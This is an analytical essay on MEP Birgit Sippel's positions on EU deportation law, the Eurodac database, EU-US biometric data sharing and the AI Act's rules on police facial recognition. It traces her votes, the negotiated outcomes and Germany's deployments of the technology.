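Five days after the pact took effect, Parliament voted 418 to 218, with 30 abstentions, to approve a regulation on deporting people who have no right to stay. It replaces a 2008 directive. Governments pressed for it because, by the Commission's count, only about one in five people whom member states order to leave do so.

Sippel did not dispute that the EU needs a returns policy. When the Commission made its proposal in 2025, she said in the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *Brunner's missed opportunity* (2025) that effective returns are part of a functioning migration system. But she had several objections to the text:

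- It extended detention to two years, with no exception for children and families.
- It would have made states carry out one another's return decisions although their asylum decisions differ widely. Germany might have had to deport someone to whom it would itself have given protection.
- It allowed "return hubs", centres in non-EU countries to which governments could send people. She considered these impractical as well as dangerous, and pointed to the money Britain had spent on its Rwanda scheme and Italy on its centres in Albania.
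- Its human rights monitoring was vague, although the Screening Regulation offered a ready model.

According to the EU's asylum agency, the EUAA, the final text allowed searches and let detention last up to 24 months, with possible extensions. It kept the hubs, but not for unaccompanied minors, and only under agreements that respect human rights and the ban on sending people into danger.

Sippel's newsletter for that week announced that the Europa-SPD would vote against what it called a merciless deportation policy. It said that the EPP had forced the text through with the far right and that the hubs had no binding legal framework. The claim about the legal framework is overstated if the law does set conditions for the agreements. The delegation's argument that such centres escape the control of the courts is stronger, because a person held outside the EU will find it very hard to enforce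 a promise made to a government inside it. The Council gave its final approval on 1 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Council adopts new rules on return* (2026).

Supporters saw the two laws as parts of one system. According to Schröter (2026), the rapporteur, Dutch liberal Malik Azmani, said the pact had secured Europe's main entrance and the new regulation its back door. This connection is awkward for Sippel, who accepted screening because it came with solidarity and monitoring, since screening also identifies and registers people whom governments can now deport under rules her delegation rejects.

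### Whether a safeguard can contain a database

Eurodac is the critics' best evidence. It began in 2003 as a fingerprint register used only to work out which country should handle an asylum claim. A 2013 law gave the police conditional access. The 2024 reform added facial images, lowered the minimum age from 14 to six and turned the register into a general tool of migration control. None of these changes required breaking a safeguard, because each new majority could rewrite the register's purpose.

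Sippel has favoured writing the limits into law and giving someone other than the data's user the power to enforce them. Experience partly supports this approach. The court narrowed the passenger data directive, and a second state can now stop some e-evidence orders. The safeguards in the bank data agreement looked weaker when they depended on the Commission's willingness to confront Washington. A later parliament could still change the law despite these checks.

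A new agreement with the US raises the same problem for data about Europeans. Since 2022 the US has demanded access to other countries' biometric databases as a condition of visa-free travel. On 20 March 2026 Sippel signed an oral question to the Commission on the "transfer of European citizens' biometric data to the Trump administration". The other signatories included members of the Left and the Greens, and her fellow Social Democrat Matjaž Nemec.

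On 10 September, the Commission proposed signing a framework agreement. The Brussels Times' *EU proposes border security deal with US as visa waiver conditions loom* (2026) reported that each member state would then make its own arrangement with Washington and supply data from national databases. The Commission says the text contains safeguards in line with EU law.

In *Leaked* (2026), the civil liberties organisation Statewatch analysed a draft from June and found few of the safeguards adequate. The draft allowed data exchanges over a "serious and genuine risk to public security and public order", which Statewatch fears could cover protesters. The American negotiators opposed a ban on transferring sensitive information, such as political opinions, because other data might reveal it indirectly anyway. EDRi's *The EU is about to sell our most sensitive data* (2026) called the visa condition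 blackmail and predicted that the Court of Justice would find the draft incompatible with EU law.

The best argument for a framework is that, without one, governments anxious to keep visa-free travel might each accept worse terms. Biometric Update's *EU weighs biometric data access deal with US* reports that Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the European Data Protection Supervisor, prefers common rules for that reason but wants the sharing limited in principle to people who travel to the US. The agreement needs Parliament's consent, which members can give or refuse but cannot make conditional on amendments. If they consent and later suspect a breach, they will have to ask the Commission to act, as they did over the bank data in 2013.

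## Biometric surveillance and police AI under the AI Act

Sippel accepted that border officials should photograph and fingerprint people who arrive irregularly. She was much stricter about systems that identify faces in a crowd, which the EU regulated in the AI Act. She worked on that law as her group's coordinator, not rapporteur, so she had less formal power over it than over the e-evidence or screening laws.

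The legal term for such systems is remote biometric identification. To find one person, software turns every face in a camera picture into a string of numbers and compares it with the strings for people on a list. If two strings are similar enough, the software alerts an officer. Police can do this live or later with recordings.

### What Sippel demanded in November 2022

While the committees were still working on their text, ten members of Parliament from several groups, including the Act's co-rapporteur Brando Benifei, hosted a meeting with 20 campaign organisations. Greens/EFA's announcement, *Stopping Biometric Mass Surveillance in Europe* (2022), gives the date as 8 November 2022. Patrick Breyer moderated the meeting and published extracts from the speeches in *EU lawmakers and civil society call on Member States*.

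Sippel called for a ban on biometric surveillance systems. She also wanted to delete Article 83 of the Commission's proposal, or at least the "loophole" in it. The article exempted AI already in use in the EU's central databases, such as SIS, VIS and Eurodac, when the new rules took effect. After other speakers described mass surveillance as a future they wanted to avoid, Sippel replied that it was already happening and that more AI would "automate and normalise a culture of suspicion".

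She then said she could not accept such systems "even if we could have systems without any error rates". This sets her apart from opponents who object mainly to the software's mistakes, such as misidentifying women and people with dark skin more often. Those mistakes are serious, but an objection based on them gets weaker as the software improves. After a trial at Berlin's Südkreuz station in 2017 and 2018, the German interior ministry reported that the software recognised more than 80% of the volunteers and wrongly flagged fewer than 0.1% of passers-by. The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, disputed the figures, but today's software is better.

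Sippel's objection is stronger the more accurate the system is. A government could use a system that never errs to identify who came to a demonstration or who visits a particular lawyer, and people who know this may stay at home. Sergey Lagodinsky, who followed the file for the Greens on LIBE, made much the same point at the meeting when he argued that civil society cannot be free under surveillance. The drawback of this position is that its defenders must also reject a system that would reliably find a kidnapped child.

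Some of the firmness was tactical. Benifei told the meeting that Parliament needed a very broad ban because the governments wanted something quite different. According to Breyer, the event ended with "several commitments" to reject any deal without a ban, though he does not name the members who made them.

### The case for facial recognition under court control

In 2021, 40 members of Parliament asked the Commission to ban biometric mass surveillance. Its president, Ursula von der Leyen, defended the technology as a way to look for missing children and criminal suspects, according to Patrick Breyer's *AI proposal*. Most governments agreed with her. The Council's common position of December 2022 did not ban police use of the technology, as Biometric Update's *EU pols divided on AI Act as deadline nears* reported.

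The EPP also wanted exceptions for missing people, terrorist threats and serious crime, with a court deciding on each use. Officers with a photograph of an abducted girl cannot watch every camera in a large station, and within a few hours she may be in another country. Supporters see little harm to other passengers if a judge approves the search, the list holds only one name and the system immediately deletes the data of everyone who doesn't match. Police already give officers photographs and ask them to look for a face.

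The two sides disagree about whether a scan harms someone it does not identify. Germany's Constitutional Court considered a similar question in 2018, when it ruled on cameras that check number plates against police lists. It held that each check interferes with the driver's rights, even if the system deletes the plate immediately, but that a sufficiently important purpose can justify it. The ruling supports Sippel's view that accuracy alone does not make a scan acceptable, but not her conclusion that no purpose could justify one.

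Her better argument against court control is that once a city has the cameras and the software, a later government can add offences to the list without installing anything. Later laws widened the uses of Eurodac in the same way. Svenja Hahn, a German liberal who followed the file for Renew, warned the meeting that some EU governments were already working against democratic principles and that nobody could assume democracy would last.

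### From the Commission's proposal to the final Act

Parliament adopted its negotiating position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to Biometric Update's *EU Parliament approves AI Act amid heated biometrics debates*. The EPP had tried and failed to reopen the biometric ban in plenary, an attempt that campaigners quoted by EUbusiness called "an aggressive last minute push". Negotiators reached a deal with the Council that December, and Parliament adopted the final text on 13 March 2024 (European Parliament, 2024).

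| Issue | Commission, 2021 | Parliament, June 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Live identification in public places | Banned for police, except to find victims and missing children, stop imminent threats or find suspects in listed crimes | Banned for everyone, without exceptions | Banned for police, with exceptions much like the Commission's |
| Identification from recordings | Allowed as "high-risk", with technical and oversight duties | Banned, unless a judge approves a search over a serious crime already committed | Allowed as high-risk; many searches for suspects need approval, for any offence |
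| Predictive policing | Allowed as high-risk | Banned if it relies on profiling, location or past offences | Banned only if a prediction about a person relies solely on profiling or personality traits |
| National security | No general exemption, only one for purely military systems | No general exemption | Exempt if the system serves only military, defence or national security purposes |
| AI in EU databases (Article 83, now 111) | Existing systems exempt unless significantly changed | Existing systems must comply within four years | Existing systems must comply by the end of 2030 |

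The governments won most of what they wanted on live identification. The final Act lets police use it to search for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to prevent a specific threat to life or a foreseeable terrorist attack, and to find suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. A court or an independent authority must approve each use beforehand, but in an emergency police can start at once and apply within 24 hours. If approval is refused, they must stop and delete the results. Police can use live identification only in member states that have passed a law allowing it.

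The rules on recordings are looser. Police who search footage for a particular suspect or convicted person need approval within 48 hours at the latest, but an administrative authority can give it. They need no approval to identify an unknown suspect for the first time if they have objective facts linked to the offence. This is probably the most common reason for running a face through a database. The Act forbids untargeted searches with no link to a crime, a threat or a missing person. According to Patrick Breyer's *AI Act threatens to make facial surveillance commonplace in Europe*, negotiators announced that searches of recordings would be limited to serious crimes, then dropped the limit in the last stage.

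The broad ban on predictive policing became a narrow one. Police may not use software that labels someone a likely burglar purely because of their age, debts and address. They may use software to support an officer's assessment if that assessment is based on verifiable facts linking the person to a burglary. The ban mostly does not cover programs that forecast which streets will have break-ins, although these can lead police to patrol the same poor districts repeatedly.

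The European Parliament secured some bans that were missing from the Commission's proposal. Its summary of the deal, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, lists bans on systems that sort people by sensitive characteristics such as religion or race, and on building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet or CCTV.

Sippel got part of her demand on Article 83. The permanent exemption is gone, but AI that is part of an EU database before August 2027 has until 31 December 2030 to meet the Act's requirements. Until then, only the Act's outright bans apply to it. Migrants, whose data fill the Eurodac database, therefore wait longest for the Act's protection. Parliament's version would have required those systems to comply about two years sooner. Sippel and others had publicly argued for the change, but nothing shows that she negotiated it.

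### How she voted, and how the opponents split

In the joint committee vote of 11 May 2023, Sippel, Hahn and Breyer supported the text with the strict bans. The European Parliament's *Results of roll-call votes* (2023) records 83 votes in favour, 7 against and 12 abstentions. Ten months later, Sippel voted for the final Act, Hahn abstained and Breyer voted against it, according to the European Parliament's *Results of roll-call votes* (2024). The Act passed by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions.

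Sippel did not break with her group over facial recognition in the vote on the AI Act. HowTheyVote.eu's *Artificial Intelligence Act* shows that 129 of the 130 Social Democrats who took part voted in favour and one abstained. Group discipline is an obvious possible explanation for her vote, though the roll call does not record her reasons. But she was willing to leave the group's line that day. Just before, in the same voting session, she had abstained on the European Media Freedom Act, as one of only five Social Democrats who did not support it.

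Sippel may have shared the reasoning of the SPD's Bundestag group. It had wanted far-reaching bans on biometric surveillance, but argued before the vote that it would be "fatal" to throw away years of negotiation and the good results in the rest of the law. The Act also covers AI in hiring, education, credit and medicine, and MEPs could only accept or reject the deal as a whole.

Hahn called the result an "attack on civil rights" that could permit uses known only from authoritarian states, according to Biometric Update's *AI Act facial recognition loopholes are an attack on civil rights*. In Patrick Breyer's *Pirates*, his party complained that closed negotiations had completely changed Parliament's position and that the law would effectively let police introduce error-prone facial surveillance. Amnesty International wrote in *EU* of a "devastating precedent" for other countries. Vieth-Ditlmann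 and Aszódi (2024) of AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that studies automated decisions, were more measured. In *EU Parliament votes on AI Act*, they credited the Act with basic safeguards but found "glaring loopholes" that member states would have to close.

Compared with Parliament's position, the deal is a heavy defeat. Without the Act, however, governments could also have passed laws on live facial recognition, under an older EU directive that only requires police to show that processing biometric data is strictly necessary. The Act adds a closed list of purposes and requires approval for each search. But Breyer is right that such a list can encourage governments to adopt the technology, because a minister who wants it can now present it as something the EU has already examined and allowed.

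### The European Files article

Sippel returned to the subject in *Towards Ethical and Transparent Artificial Intelligence*, an article for the magazine The European Files about how to make the AI Act work. The article is undated, but she wrote it as a member of Parliament's working group on the Act, so it almost certainly dates from October 2024 or later.

Sippel puts human oversight first. She argues that high-risk systems must not become unaccountable "black boxes" and that AI should add to human judgment without replacing it. She also supports the fundamental rights impact assessment, which requires certain users of high-risk AI, including public authorities, to work out beforehand whom a system could harm. She writes that identifying people later from recordings "could enhance security and aid in criminal investigations" but needs careful rules against abuse. She expects governments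 to stretch the national security exemption and reports that Parliament has urged the Commission to propose a law for checking claims that it applies.

The article is softer than her 2022 speech, in which she said that no degree of accuracy could make biometric surveillance acceptable. In the article, she attributes the danger to systems that police use "without adequate safeguards", which implies that they could be tolerable with adequate ones. She also describes Parliament as having pushed for "strict limitations", a mild phrase for the full ban on live identification that it voted for.

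Sippel now treats the issue as a matter of regulation rather than principle, but her views may have changed less than this suggests. The law had already passed, and a member who helps to monitor it has little use for arguing that it should be different. In the article, she again raises her main concern, that surveillance discourages people from speaking freely and taking part in politics. She also did not mention recordings separately in the published extracts from 2022, so she may always have thought them less dangerous than live cameras.

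Her new position depends on oversight, and the Act's oversight rules are weak. In a joint statement of April 2024, AlgorithmWatch (2024) pointed out that police and migration authorities do not have to publish summaries of their impact assessments. They register their high-risk systems in a non-public part of the EU database, and they can avoid reporting an assessment to the supervisory authority for "exceptional reasons of public security". Only the Commission and certain national authorities can access that part of the database, so Sippel's working group cannot look up which police forces use which systems.

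National security is even harder to regulate at EU level, because the treaties leave it to the member states. The EU's Court of Justice has held that a government cannot escape EU law merely by invoking national security, but someone has to bring a case first, and people rarely learn that a secret service has searched for their face. The law Sippel mentions would help if it made governments justify the exemption to a body that can see the files, but the same governments would have to agree to it.

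### The AI Omnibus

Parliament voted on the AI Omnibus in June 2026, before most of the AI Act's duties applied. In Sippel's newsletter for that plenary week, the Europa-SPD delegation objected that the negotiated text went well beyond simplification and favoured large parts of industry. The text would partly exempt manufacturers covered by the EU's machinery rules from the AI Act, which the delegation expected to increase complexity and legal uncertainty and weaken consumer protection.

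The Social Democrats welcomed a ban on "nudifier" programs, which use AI to undress or sexualise people in pictures, because it puts a duty on the companies that supply the AI. They backed the compromise in the end so that the revised rules could take effect quickly. As in March 2024, they disliked important parts of the deal but thought that losing it would be worse.

The Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems in areas such as policing from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The delegation did not mention this delay, the change that matters most for police AI. The postponed duties include the approval rule for searching recordings and the general obligation to assess effects on fundamental rights. The provisions on recordings that Sippel promised to "carefully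 scrutinise" therefore do not yet bind any police force. The ban on live identification and its exceptions have applied since February 2025.

### Germany as a test

Member states can choose not to allow live facial recognition. On the day Parliament adopted the Act, the open letter *Menschenrechte schützen* (2024), published by AlgorithmWatch, asked the Bundestag for a national ban. Germany once looked likely to pass one. Hahn had told the 2022 meeting that the German government, a coalition led by the SPD, was the only one in the Council opposed to the technology, because its coalition agreement required it to be.

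In July 2025, Hesse became the first German state to use live facial recognition, in the district around Frankfurt's main station. The SPD governs Hesse as the CDU's junior partner. Police can use the system, with a judge's order, to search for missing people, victims of trafficking or sexual exploitation, and people they believe to be planning a terrorist attack. The state's interior minister, Roman Poseck of the CDU, defends the system on these grounds, which von der Leyen also gave in 2021.

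Frankfurt is close to the best case for the technology, with narrow purposes and a court involved. Sippel's 2022 demand would still have ruled it out, since the cameras measure the face of every commuter who passes. Judging it by her later article would require evidence of how many faces the system has scanned, how many alerts were right and how many missing people the police found who would otherwise have stayed missing. The Act requires national authorities to report on live identification to the Commission every year, but the Commission publishes only aggregated figures, which may be of little use for assessing one station district.

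In October 2024, while the SPD still held the chancellery, the Bundestag voted to let federal police compare photographs of suspects with pictures on the internet. The Bundesrat, the chamber of the state governments, blocked that law, but a companion law gave the asylum office a similar power to establish applicants' identities. The present coalition of Christian Democrats and the SPD revived the police plan in its 2025 agreement, and the interior ministry under Alexander Dobrindt began drafting legislation that summer.

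Searching the internet for a suspect's face may conflict with the Act's ban on indiscriminate collection of faces. Such a search needs a database of billions of pictures gathered and measured in advance, because nobody can compare a photograph with the whole internet from scratch each time. The American company Clearview AI built its business on such a database. Matthias Marx of the Chaos Computer Club has complained that Clearview took his facial data, according to Biometric Update's *Newest leak of EU’s AI Act doesn’t satisfy naysayers on biometric surveillance*. The ban also covers the use of AI systems that build these databases, so a government might not avoid it by buying the service from a company, even if it searched only for named suspects and kept no database of its own.

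Left Party members of the Bundestag want to end the uncertainty with a national ban. In *Für öffentliche Räume ohne automatisierte biometrische Erkennungssysteme*, Vogtschmidt, Bünger and colleagues argue that gaps in the Act allow mass surveillance to expand, above all because it does not clearly ban remote biometric identification. A German law could also cover the domestic intelligence service, which is exempt from the AI Act when it uses a system purely for national security.
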